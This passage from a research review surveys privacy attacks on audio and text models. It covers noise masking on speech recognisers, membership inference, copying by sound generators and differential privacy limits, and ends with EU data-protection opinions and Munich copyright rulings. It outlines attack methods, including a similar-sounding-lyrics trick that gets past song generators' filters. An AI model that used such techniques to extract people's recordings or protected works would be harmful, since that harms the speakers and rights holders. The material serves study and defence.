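For both CLAP and ConvNeXt, speech was easier to recover from the more detailed of the two forms of embedding. Size isn't the only factor, because EnCodec and the larger form of ConvNeXt produce a similar number of values but gave very different results. EnCodec is trained to preserve the sound, while ConvNeXt only has to preserve what helps it classify sounds.

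The reconstructions were approximate waveforms of instrumental music. Glytsos and McFee removed the vocals because their generator had been trained on instrumental audio and sound effects, so the experiment didn't test whether words or voices could be recovered. A generator trained on speech might do better or worse.

An embedding can reveal who is speaking even when the audio reconstructed from it is poor. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026) tested encoders used to detect sounds such as alarms and breaking glass. The attacker had the embeddings but not the audio, and had a speaker label for one two-second clip from each of five people. The attacker then used a simple classifier to try to identify who was speaking in other clips.

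With embeddings from a version of CLAP, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The other three encoders, PANNs, AST and YAMNet, gave 52%, 51% and 43%. CLAP had been among the hardest encoders to invert in the music experiment, although Glytsos and McFee used a different version. An embedding may lose most of the detail needed to rebuild a sound but keep enough to distinguish a few speakers.

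The attack recovered neither words nor a waveform, and 100 clips from five people are too few to show how well it would work on a larger group. The clips came from Common Voice, whose volunteers record themselves, so the classifier might also have recognised a microphone or a room. A similar test identified gender with 73% to 100% accuracy. But the same five people could appear in both the training and test clips, so the classifier might have learned to recognise them individually.

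## What speech recognisers and audio generators memorise

Extraction attacks have succeeded only partly in moving from text to audio models. Researchers have recovered single names from speech recognisers and near copies of short sound clips from audio generators. Nobody appears to have extracted a complete private recording of someone speaking. The evidence that models memorise voices comes mainly from membership inference, in which the attacker already has a recording.

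### Names from speech recognisers

A speech recogniser can output words it has memorised, but only in response to sound. *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack called noise masking, in which the attacker replaces part of a recording with noise and checks what text the recogniser outputs for that part. The attacker needs only black-box access.

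They attacked a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings. They chose sentences in which a name follows "mister" and replaced the name, plus a tenth of a second on either side, with silence or noise. In one example, the original words were "mister soames was somehow", and the recogniser transcribed them as "mister havisham was somehow". The table shows the results when silence replaced the name.

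| Recording given to the recogniser | Correct name | Any name from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original training recording | 11.8% | 55.2% |
| Training sentence in a synthetic voice | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| Test recording, not used in training | 0.9% | 49.1% |
| Test sentence in a synthetic voice | 1.9% | 35.8% |

The difference between 11.8% and 0.9% is good evidence of memorisation, because there were about 9,600 training sentences. The second column is much weaker evidence. The recogniser has learned that a name usually follows "mister", so even in sentences it was not trained on, it often supplies a name from the training data that has no connection to the sentence.

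The attack worked much less well when a synthetic voice read the same training sentence, so the model seems to have memorised the particular recording. An attacker would therefore need the original audio with the secret removed, such as a published interview with the names bleeped out. The attack also worked less well when Amid and colleagues made every gap the same length instead of matching it to the name. The recogniser then gave the correct name only about 6% of the time. The original length may have helped the recogniser identify the name, or the change may have made the recording less similar to the one in the training data.

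They also tested defences. Training on recordings with added background noise, a common way to make recognisers more robust, raised the share of correct names from 7.9% to 13.5% when the gap contained noise. Also silencing one random word in each training recording, and deleting it from the transcript, reduced the share to 5.9%. When the gap was silent, the two methods together reduced it to 0.3%.

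Some recognisers also use a separate language model to help with rare words. Huang, Chien and colleagues designed a way to detect canaries in that language model's training text by querying only the combined recogniser (*Detecting Unintended Memorization in Language-Model-Fused ASR*, 2022). A recogniser may therefore retain private text even if nobody read it aloud.

### Names from recordings without transcripts

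Developers often build speech recognisers on an encoder trained on recordings without transcripts. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) tested whether such an encoder retains names even though it has never processed text. They trained one on LibriLight, a large audiobook collection, then fine-tuned it to transcribe speech. The fine-tuning data contained no sentences with names after titles such as "mister", so any such name the attack recovered should have come from the earlier training.

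They tried five noise samples on each recording. For about 1.5% of the recordings from the encoder's training data, at least one sample produced the correct name. The attack recovered no correct names from the roughly 80 test recordings, but a success rate of 1.5% would have produced only about one. An encoder trained without any sentences that contained such names was a better control. Against that encoder, the attack recovered the correct name for at most 0.3% of about 1,000 recordings.

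This control also shows that it means little when a recogniser fills the gap with some name. The recogniser did so for 11% to 14% of recordings with the original encoder and for 10% to 12% with the encoder trained without those sentences. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the remaining names came from sentences without titles.

An attacker can improve the odds by ignoring transcripts in which the recogniser wrote nothing in the gap. Even then, at most 8.5% of the remaining attempts on the original encoder gave the correct name, so an attacker who can't check the answers would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

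### Testing recognisers with sped-up speech

Canaries are harder to use with speech recognisers than with language models. A good recogniser can transcribe a random sentence that it has never heard, so an accurate transcript doesn't show that it memorised the recording. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, solved this with canaries that are almost impossible to understand, in which a synthetic voice reads seven random words at four times the usual speed. Models that had not trained on these recordings got nearly every character wrong.

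They added 20 such canaries to the training data at each of five frequencies, from one copy to 16. They measured exposure by comparing the recogniser's accuracy on each canary with its accuracy on 20,000 similar recordings it had not trained on. The highest possible exposure was about 14.3 bits. In a model with 600 million parameters, canaries that appeared 16 times almost always reached this limit.

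Clipping the gradients during training nearly eliminated the effect, because it limits how much one example can change the model in a single step. When Wang and colleagues clipped each recording's gradient separately, exposure fell to about 1 bit, roughly that of a canary in the middle of the ranking. But training the larger model this way took about twice as long.

A version that takes less compute clips the average gradient that each processor computes for a small group of recordings. Wang, Thakkar and colleagues tested it with groups of four in *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024). Without clipping, even canaries with a single copy had an average exposure of 4.8 bits, which corresponds to the model transcribing them more accurately than about 96% of the unseen recordings. With clipping, exposure stayed at 1 bit for canaries with up to four copies.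 Clipping also made the model more accurate on the harder LibriSpeech test, reducing its word error rate from 3.99% to 3.80%.

However, the clipped model produced no text for these canaries. A test based on transcripts can't detect whether the model retained anything else about them, and the model may be less likely to produce an empty transcript for ordinary speech. The test also doesn't measure how much an attacker could extract, because the tester plays the entire recording to the model, and an attacker who had that recording could just slow it down and listen.

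### Audio language models

Newer systems connect an audio encoder to a large language model, which can then transcribe a recording or answer questions about it. No one appears to have published noise-masking or sped-up-canary tests of these systems. *When Helpful Context Leaks* (2026) examines a related risk in two of them, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal. It measures how often the model replaces a spoken word with one from background text supplied with the recording. Such substitutions can expose private information in that text, but they aren't evidence of memorised training data.

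Researchers have tested audio language models with membership inference instead. They usually report AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training recording above a random recording from outside the training data; random guessing gives 0.5.

A high score can be misleading if the two groups of recordings differ in some other way. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* checks for this with classifiers that have no access to the model under attack. One uses only acoustic features, such as pitch, loudness and traces of the recording equipment. The table compares this classifier with an attack on Audio Flamingo 3, an open model whose developers documented its training data.

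| Dataset | Attack on the model | Acoustic classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech: audiobooks | 0.938 | 0.998 |
| GigaSpeech: speech from mixed sources | 0.876 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM: talks | 0.700 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli: parliamentary speeches | 0.620 | 0.667 |
| SPGISpeech: company earnings calls | 0.519 | 0.520 |
| Clotho: everyday sounds | 0.524 | 0.482 |

The LibriSpeech result may not show severe leakage, because the acoustic classifier separated the training recordings from the test recordings almost perfectly without the model. On SPGISpeech and Clotho, where the two groups were well matched, the attack did little better than guessing. Most of its apparent success therefore probably came from differences between the datasets' training and test portions. GigaSpeech is a possible exception, because the attack beat the acoustic classifier and two others, one based on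 the words and one on file details. But a classifier that combined all these features might have matched the attack.

The paper also argues that the models remember a particular voice together with particular words. Replacing the original audio with silence, noise or synthetic speech lowered the attack's score to about 0.5. This evidence is weak. The largest drop for speech was on VoxPopuli, where replacing the audio also removed the acoustic differences that the classifier had detected. On SPGISpeech, the score was only 0.519 before the replacement. Noise masking supports the claim better, because recognisers rarely recovered a name when a synthetic voice read the training sentence.

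In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided mismatched groups by assigning recordings at random. They collected 1,285 YouTube recordings published in 2026, fine-tuned three older audio language models on half of them, and kept the other half for comparison. Classifiers without access to the models could barely tell the two halves apart, with accuracies of 51% to 53%.

Their attacker has a recording but doesn't know which questions and answers the developer paired with it during training. The attacker prompts the model to write 30 questions about the recording and answer them, then measures the model's confidence in each answer. The method scored at most 0.56, 0.59 and 0.60 on the three models, while most earlier methods scored close to 0.5. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of recordings outside the training set, it identified about 10% of the training recordings at best.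 If half of the recordings an attacker tested were training recordings, about a third of those flagged would be false alarms.

Attackers did much better when they knew the original questions and answers, scoring about 0.82 on the two models tested this way. In the same kind of test before fine-tuning, they had scored about 0.5 on both models, so the models must have learned something about these particular examples. Most of the signal depended on the sound, because the score fell to between 0.58 and 0.59 when Sun and colleagues added noise as loud as the recording.

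Longer training and more trainable parameters both increased leakage. On one model, the method that used no known questions scored 0.56 at first and 0.67 as the number of trainable parameters grew. All these experiments fine-tuned only the language model, not the audio encoder, so they don't show how much an encoder would memorise.

### Copies from audio generators

Audio generators can reproduce training sounds directly. Most research on this concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it to produce a sound that fits a written description. In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) examined TANGO, a model trained on about 45,000 ten-second clips of everyday sounds. They gave it the caption of each training clip and searched the training data for near copies of its output.

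Their main method turns each clip into a coarse mel-spectrogram and compares it with every training clip. Some sounds resemble almost everything, so the method corrects the similarity $s(q,r)$ between an output $q$ and a training clip $r$:

$$\hat{s}(q,r) = s(q,r) - \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(q,b_k)$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_K$ are the $K$ clips most similar to $q$ in a separate background collection, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The researchers used $K = 5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. They then inspected the pairs with the highest scores and counted a match only if both clips contained nearly identical complex patterns of sound, which excluded steady noises and tones.

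When Bralios and colleagues trained the model on only 1,000 clips, more than 90% of its outputs were almost exact copies. When they trained it on 5,000 clips, the search flagged 178 outputs, of which 31 were copies. For the model trained on the full dataset, they estimated about five to ten copies per 10,000 training clips.

Copying therefore increased sharply as the training set shrank. But all three models trained for about the same number of steps, so the model with the smallest training set processed each clip about 45 times as often as the model trained on the full set. The experiment can't separate the effect of a small dataset from the effect of this repetition. A company that fine-tunes a generator on a few hundred private recordings might create both conditions.

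The counts for the two larger training sets are probably too low. A second search, based on CLAP embeddings, found 28 copies from the model trained on 5,000 clips, but only two of them were among the 31 found by the first search. The searches found no copies of clips from the 88 groups of duplicates in the training data, although duplicated passages are usually easier to extract from text models.

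### Preventing copies

A developer can try to stop a model from copying training clips while it generates a sound. *Mitigating Data Replication in Text-to-Audio Generative Diffusion Models through Anti-Memorization Guidance* (Messina, Ronchini and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Stable Audio Open, an open generator of sound effects and music. At each step, the method finds the training clip most similar to the unfinished output. If the similarity is too high, it steers the output away from that clip and its caption, and reduces the influence of the user's prompt.

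They tested it on 60 clips chosen because the model seemed likely to copy them. Average similarity to the training data, measured with CLAP, fell from 0.69 to 0.40. But the match between the sound and the user's description also fell, from 0.32 to 0.14, although they claim in the abstract that the method preserves this match.

The fall in similarity may also overstate the benefit. The method works by lowering CLAP similarity, so that measure can't test it independently. When measured with MERT, a different music encoder, similarity fell much less, from 0.95 to 0.89. Messina and colleagues did not count how many near copies remained. The defence also requires access to the training data whenever someone uses the model, so it can't protect a model that people download without that data.

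### Songs and compositions

Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) report in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that few developers of music generators measure memorisation. Among major releases, they name YuE, an open song generator, as an exception. The developers of MusicGen ran a narrower test, in which they gave the model the start of a training piece and checked how closely its continuation matched the original. Outsiders often can't run their own tests because they don't know which recordings the model was trained on. Of the 105 entries in the tutorial's tables of systems, 43 describe the training data only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web.

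Available evidence shows that song generators can reproduce protected work. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe an attack that replaces the words of famous lyrics with others that sound similar. The new lyrics get past filters that block the originals, but the model still associates their sound with the song it memorised.

In July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled that two versions of Suno, a commercial song generator, infringed the rights in six compositions. The judgment, which isn't final, covered both memorisation in the models and their outputs. A composition consists of a melody and often lyrics, so a model can reproduce one without copying a particular recording or singer.

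Membership inference on music has been less successful. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025) attacked MuseGAN, an older model that generates notes instead of sound. One attack correctly identified 50.36% of the training samples when about half of all the samples came from the training data. In a second test, designed to encourage memorisation, it identified only 11%.

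Chow and colleagues describe the second result as even worse, but only about 10% of the samples in that test came from the training data, so guessing would have done about as well. The attack failed equally in both tests. We can infer little from the result about current generators, which produce sound and use different methods.

### Voices in text-to-speech models

Speech generators are the most obvious place to look for memorised voices. Many current text-to-speech models take a short reference recording and read any text in the speaker's voice. Companies fine-tune them on private recordings, for example to produce audiobooks in a particular narrator's voice.

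In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used membership inference on three such models, each fine-tuned on two collections of British and other English speech. Their strongest attack requires a recording and its transcript. The attacker gives the model both, asks it to read the transcript in the same voice, and measures how closely the output matches the recording. A model trained on the recording should reproduce details such as timing and emphasis more faithfully.

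Speech varies in pace, so the attacker first stretches or compresses the two recordings to line up matching sounds. A small neural network then converts the similarities over time into a single score. To train this network, the attacker fine-tunes a separate copy of the same public model on other data, which provides examples of recordings that were and weren't used in training.

The attack achieved an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 for individual recordings. It still worked when the recordings inside and outside the training data came from the same speakers, so the models must have retained more than what each speaker generally sounds like. A related attack, which tests whether any recordings of a given person were in the training data, always achieved an AUC above 0.80 and sometimes close to 1. These results are much stronger than those for audio language models, perhaps because text-to-speech models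 learn to reproduce the sound itself.

Averages can also hide the risk to particular people. *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End to End Automation Speech Recognition Models* reports that regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, reduced the overall accuracy of membership inference on a speech recogniser to 52%. Yet for 25.3% of speakers, more than three quarters of the recordings that the attack labelled as training data really were training data. Some speakers could have passed this mark by chance if the test used few recordings of each. Cai and colleagues also found that some recordings were more exposed than others, including those with few silences and a lot of high-frequency sound.

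None of these attacks recovers a voice or a sentence that the attacker doesn't already have. Extracting words from a text-to-speech model may be especially difficult, because it produces speech only from text the user types in. With GPT-2, an attacker could keep sampling until a private sentence appeared.

Voices are a more plausible target. Older text-to-speech models could speak only in the voices of a fixed group of people from their training data, so they reproduced those voices by design. If a newer model has been fine-tuned on private recordings, an attacker might give it a reference recording of someone not in those recordings and check whether the output drifts towards one of the private voices. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

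Some speech language models generate the words as well as the audio, so they could leak both words and voices from their training data. An attacker could sample from one repeatedly, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2, and search the output for training recordings. There appears to be no published large-scale study of this attack.

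## Do few known attacks mean low risk?

The small number of published attacks on text and speech classifiers is weak evidence that these models are safe. Researchers may not have tried many attacks, and a failed attack rules out only the method that failed. But a leak produced in a laboratory may matter little in practice if it requires access or knowledge that real attackers lack. Regulators and courts have begun to choose between these positions.

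### The sceptical case

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that most privacy attacks are less effective in real conditions than the research literature suggests. The paper objects to European regulation that treats publishing a trained model as equivalent in risk to publishing the training data. Someone with only the model must attack it to learn anything about the data, and Domingo-Ferrer looks for basic limits on what such attacks can reveal.

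An attacker who knows a neighbour's age, job and postcode might use membership inference to test whether a record with those details was in the training data. Suppose the test indicates that it was. Unless the data covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details, so the neighbour can plausibly deny being included. If the data covers everyone, membership is no secret. The attacker might still learn something confidential, such as the neighbour's income, but only if all the matching records have similar incomes. The main exception is a dataset whose members all share a sensitive condition, such as a disease.

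To be worrying, an attack should also be reliable, take a reasonable amount of computation, and work on an accurate model that is not overfitted (fitted to its training data at the expense of new data). A review that Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote found no membership attack that met all these requirements.

Property inference attacks reveal general facts about a training set, such as whether an image generator was trained mainly on pictures of white men. Domingo-Ferrer considers them a minor threat to privacy because such facts seldom reveal anything about any particular person.

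The argument against reconstruction is about the size of the search. If a record contains $H$ bits of information, finding it by trial and error is as hard as guessing a random cryptographic key of $H$ bits, which is infeasible from about 64 bits. For a table with $d$ columns, where column $i$ has $|A_i|$ possible values, an attacker who tested every possible record would need

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} |A_i|$$

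membership tests, and the best tests require training several extra models. The attacker could test only the likeliest records, but unusual records tend to be more sensitive. For text and images, testing every possibility is hopeless. Domingo-Ferrer regards prompting a language model for someone's details as another form of guessing.

Gradient inversion avoids this search, but the attacker has to see updates during training, which in practice means federated or other decentralised learning. An attacker who does reconstruct something also has no objective way to tell whether it was in the training data. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that differential privacy, which can reduce a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more, may often be unnecessary.

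### How well the argument fits text and speech

The comparison with a cryptographic key fails when an attacker can check a sequence piece by piece. Twenty random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary contain about 312 bits, far above the 64-bit limit, yet DAGER recovers whole sentences from gradients because it tests one token at a time. Language models also give a separate probability for each token. The comparison also fails when the secret is short. A six-digit code has only about 20 bits, so an attacker who knows the rest of the message could try every code.

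Not all attacks on language models rely on guessing. Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2 without having to decide in advance whose details to look for.

The argument about deniability applies better to tables than to text or speech. Many people share an age, a job and a postcode, but two people rarely write the same paragraph or make the same recording. If a membership test correctly identifies a recording as training data, the speaker can't plausibly attribute it to someone else. However, the attacker must already have the recording, which limits what they learn. The argument also relies on attackers being uncertain, but an insurer or employer might act on a strong suspicion.

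Domingo-Ferrer's argument about verification is stronger. Attackers who reconstructed fields from document models could not tell the few correct answers from the many wrong ones, and attacks on face recognisers often produce convincing faces of the wrong person. But a detailed signal can let attackers check their results, as the gradient did for Shrikanth and colleagues.

The paper also cites evidence that membership attacks barely beat guessing on the data used to pre-train language models but do much better on fine-tuning data. The reassuring result is therefore about pre-training, and it doesn't show that the data used to fine-tune a text classifier is safe.

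The argument that the risk is low is strongest when an attacker has only a trained text classifier, but the few published attacks on these models used weak priors.

### What a classifier could contain

Security researchers usually plan for a stronger attacker than they expect to meet, because a defence that stops the strong attacker also stops weaker ones. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, for example, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) assume an attacker who knows the model's parameters, how the developer trained it, and every training record except one. They call this attacker unrealistic, but their results show how much a classifier can retain.

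For simple models, the attacker can calculate the missing record exactly. Consider logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability that record $x_i$ belongs to class 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. In the basic version, complete training makes two sums over all the records equal zero: the sum of the errors $p_i-y_i$, and the sum of the errors multiplied by the records. An attacker who computes both sums over the set $K$ of known records can attribute any remainder to the missing one, which must be

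$$x = \frac{\sum_{i\in K}(p_i-y_i)\,x_i}{\sum_{i\in K}(p_i-y_i)}$$

The record $x$ doesn't have to be an image. If the classifier took word counts as input, this calculation would reveal how often each word appeared in the missing text, but not the word order.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained many similar models, each with a different record in place of the missing one, and trained another network to work out the record from a model's parameters. The second network recovered recognisable images from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker saw only the logits for a few hundred test images.

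The attack by Balle and colleagues failed when the attacker didn't know the model's random starting values. The need to know these values gives less protection to a text classifier fine-tuned from a public model, because anyone can download nearly all of them. However, the largest classifier they attacked had about 100,000 parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT. It remains unknown whether the method would work on a model as large as BERT, or on text.

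### A limit that holds for every kind of data

Differential privacy limits every attack on the trained model, including attacks that nobody has invented. A training method $M$ satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $E$ of possible trained models,

$$P[M(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D')\in E]$$

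A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. Let $\kappa$ be the attacker's best chance of guessing the record well enough without using the model. Balle and colleagues prove that, with the model, the chance of success is at most

$$\gamma = \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

To see why, imagine replacing the secret record with a fixed dummy before training. The resulting model contains no information about the secret, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most $\kappa$. Putting the real record back can multiply the probability of any outcome, including a successful attack, by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

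If the secret is one of a million equally likely six-digit codes, $\kappa$ is 0.0001%. The attacker's chance is then at most about 0.002% when $\varepsilon$ is 3 and about 2% when it is 10. When $\varepsilon$ is above 13.8, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees no protection.

Balle and colleagues cite a slightly tighter limit, $e^{\varepsilon}/(m+e^{\varepsilon}-1)$, for exact recovery of one of $m$ equally likely values. The table uses this limit to compare secrets of different lengths.

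| Secret | Chance of guessing without the model | Limit when ε is 3 | Limit when ε is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 50% | 95% | more than 99.99% |
| Four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Six-digit code | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 2.2% |
| Nine-digit number | 0.0000001% | 0.000002% | 0.002% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker who doesn't know the other training records will usually do worse. The type of data affects the limit only through $\kappa$. The same limit applies to a six-digit code whether someone types it, photographs it or reads it aloud, provided the code is equally hard for the attacker to guess in each case.

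The bound also weakens the sceptical objection to differential privacy. Hiding whether a record was in the training data requires a small $\varepsilon$, but a larger one can still protect a long secret. In tests on handwritten digits, Balle and colleagues stopped their own attack with a large $\varepsilon$ and almost no loss of accuracy. Text and speech models may lose more accuracy. The noise that stopped Dang and colleagues' attack on a speech recogniser nearly doubled the recogniser's word error rate on clear recordings.

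### Repeated secrets and partial recovery

The guarantee covers one record, but one person's words or voice may appear in many. If a secret appears in $k$ records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 3, the limit on the chance of recovering a six-digit code rises from 0.002% for one record to 0.8% for three. With five records, such as when an email thread quotes the same message five times, the limit disappears. A speaker who contributes hundreds of clips has almost no protection unless the developer treats all the clips as a single record, which requires more noise.

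*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem for a company that trains a model on its own code. For each secret, the company limits the probability that an attacker can recover it, given the chance of guessing it beforehand. The method then chooses training examples so that no secret appears too often. In tests, this cut the necessary noise about eightfold and reduced the model's loss on new data by about 7.5%.

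The company still has to identify which examples contain each secret, and Ganesh and colleagues describe this as an open problem. In a speech dataset, speaker labels could show which recordings contain a person's voice, but not which ones mention that person's illness.

Partial recovery can also do harm. Balle and colleagues give the example of an attacker who reconstructs a photograph with the wrong background but the correct number plate on a car. Counting partial matches as successes raises $\kappa$. An attacker who needs only four of a code's six digits in the right places has a 0.13% chance of succeeding by guessing alone. When $\varepsilon$ is 3, the limit on the attacker's chance of success is 2.6%, more than a thousand times the limit for the whole code. When $\varepsilon$ is 10, there is no limit. The problem is worse for text because context narrows the possibilities. If an attacker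 knows everything in a medical note except whether a test was positive, the secret has only two possible values and belongs in the first row of the table, however long the note is.

Most developers can't put their own $\varepsilon$ directly into the formula, because the usual training method adds Gaussian noise and satisfies only relaxed versions of differential privacy. Balle and colleagues prove bounds for some of these versions, but Ganesh and colleagues call those bounds loose and derive tighter ones. They also cite research in which training methods with the same relaxed guarantee gave very different protection against reconstruction.

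*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) claims that an attacker who tampers with training can recover a secret from a language model despite differential privacy. The evidence comes from one secret, a nine-digit number, and one model, GPT-2 Small. The number ranked first among the candidates only when the noise was too weak to give any privacy guarantee ($\varepsilon$ was infinite). When $\varepsilon$ was 10, it reached the top 100 but not the top 50. This does not contradict the differential privacy bound, which holds whatever the other training records contain, even if some are poisoned.

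The same test does support the worry that a privacy guarantee can make a model much less useful. The model's loss on new text was about 0.7 with negligible noise and 4.8 when $\varepsilon$ was 10, which would make it nearly useless to a developer.

Differential privacy in training also doesn't protect data that people submit to the finished model. RAND's *Input Extraction*, which covers attacks that recover such inputs, lists text, audio samples and sensor data among possible targets. RAND rates both the difficulty and the consequences of these attacks as moderate to high.

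### Health records and sensor readings

The same questions apply to models of health records and time series as to text and speech models. A patient's history can be a list of coded diagnoses, prescriptions and visits, which is as discrete as text. A time series, such as a day of heart-rate readings, is made of numbers that can vary by small amounts, as sound does. If discreteness were the main protection, health records would be much safer from reconstruction than heart-rate data.

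Attack researchers seem to have paid little attention to patient histories or sensor readings over time. The common datasets that Yang and colleagues list include neither. This is only weak evidence that such studies are rare, because medical journals may contain attacks that surveys of machine-learning research miss.

The sceptical case is weaker for structured health records than for free text. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that attackers can test every possibility when a table's columns have few values, as many fields in a health record do. An attacker who knows most of a patient's history and wants to know which of 20 diagnoses completes it needs only 20 membership tests, although those tests may be unreliable.

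Domingo-Ferrer also makes an exception for a phone that uses its owner's health readings in federated learning. Since all the data on the phone concerns one person, a general property of that dataset is a fact about the owner. If an attacker learns from the phone's update that the readings show an irregular heartbeat, they learn that the owner probably has one, without reconstructing any of the readings.

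Differential privacy provides a limit here too. For a yes-or-no fact, it restricts how far the model can change the odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{odds after seeing the model} \le e^{\varepsilon}\times \text{odds before}$$

Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient has a certain disease. After seeing the model, the attacker's estimate can rise to at most 17% when $\varepsilon$ is 3, but to as much as 99.6% when it is 10. A hospital could accidentally allow an $\varepsilon$ of 10 by treating each visit as a separate record. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 per visit, a patient with 20 visits would have a total $\varepsilon$ of 10.

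### When a model counts as anonymous

European Union data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. If a trained model counts as anonymous, its developer can share it without treating it as personal data, and people in the training data can't demand that the developer remove their data from the model.

In July 2024, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state authority, published *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper concluding that language models do not store personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The authority argues that neither these fragments nor the learned relationships between them refer to a particular person. On this view, people can ask for corrections to a chatbot's output but not to the model, and unlawful training does not make later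 use of the model unlawful.

The Hamburg authority acknowledges that attackers have extracted training data. But under European case law, information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person lawfully and without disproportionate effort. The authority argues that privacy attacks may take too much effort to meet this test, because they require expertise, money and access to the original training data.

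The argument about tokens would also apply to every document on a computer. Each is stored as numbers that have no meaning in isolation, but it can still be about someone. The argument about effort is better, but whether it holds depends on the attack. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT was cheap and did not require OpenAI's training data. However, the researchers confirmed their matches against public web text, which an attacker could not do for private records.

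The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) advises these authorities to judge each model separately, because a model's parameters can retain personal data even if the developer never intended it to reveal any. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the probability that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the probability that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

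The requirement covers every person, so a low average success rate is not enough. Cai and colleagues found that some recordings were much easier than others to identify as training data, and a developer would have to consider the people in the easily identified recordings. The opinion also covers probabilistic extraction, whereas the sceptical argument about membership inference is about whether an attacker can be certain.

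The EDPB says that a model that withstands widely known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks. The developer must document why the model is anonymous, and an authority that can't confirm the claim may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A lack of research therefore doesn't count in the developer's favour. It also makes the evidence harder to produce, because there are far fewer established attacks to run on a speech recogniser than on a face recogniser.

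Under the EDPB's opinion, an authority can expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees use. The opinion recommends that authorities check for techniques such as differential privacy, but it sets no value for $\varepsilon$ and no numerical threshold for "insignificant". It is unclear whether a 2% ceiling on the chance of recovering a six-digit code would count as insignificant.

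Some speech models can't be anonymous because they are designed to reproduce personal data. The EDPB's example is a generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice.

The consequences also differ from those in Hamburg's account. If a model was trained unlawfully and still contains personal data, its later use may be unlawful. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer trained it. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), has since said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

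### Memorised lyrics and songs in court

Courts have considered the same technical question in copyright cases. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that two versions of the model behind ChatGPT contained the disputed song lyrics in a form that users could retrieve. It held that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the model stored the lyrics as probabilities instead of plain text. It also held that the copyright exceptions for text and data mining did not apply, because copies inside a model don't serve analysis.

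The court established memorisation by comparing the lyrics with ChatGPT's output. PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. This qualifies Domingo-Ferrer's point about verification, because the person who wrote the original can recognise it even if an attacker does not know whether the output is genuine. Someone could likewise recognise their own medical history in a chatbot's answer.

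The judgment undermines Hamburg's technical claim that a model holds only abstract relationships between tokens. But it doesn't settle the data protection question, because copyright doesn't depend on whether a text identifies anyone or how much effort an attacker would need. The nine lyrics were also well known, so they probably appeared many times in the training data, unlike a single patient's letter.

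In July 2026, the same court extended this reasoning to sound in its ruling against Suno, though the case concerned compositions rather than voices. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* describes how Suno's system divides audio into segments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately discards some of the detail. The court still found that the model contained reproductions, and compared it with MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail. On this view, a model can contain a copy of a recording even if it can't reproduce the recording perfectly.

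Other courts may disagree. Days before the OpenAI judgment, a UK court ruled in a case that the picture agency Getty brought against the developer of an image generator. The Munich court's view that a model can contain copies of its training data contradicts that ruling, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out. The OpenAI judgment was also still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

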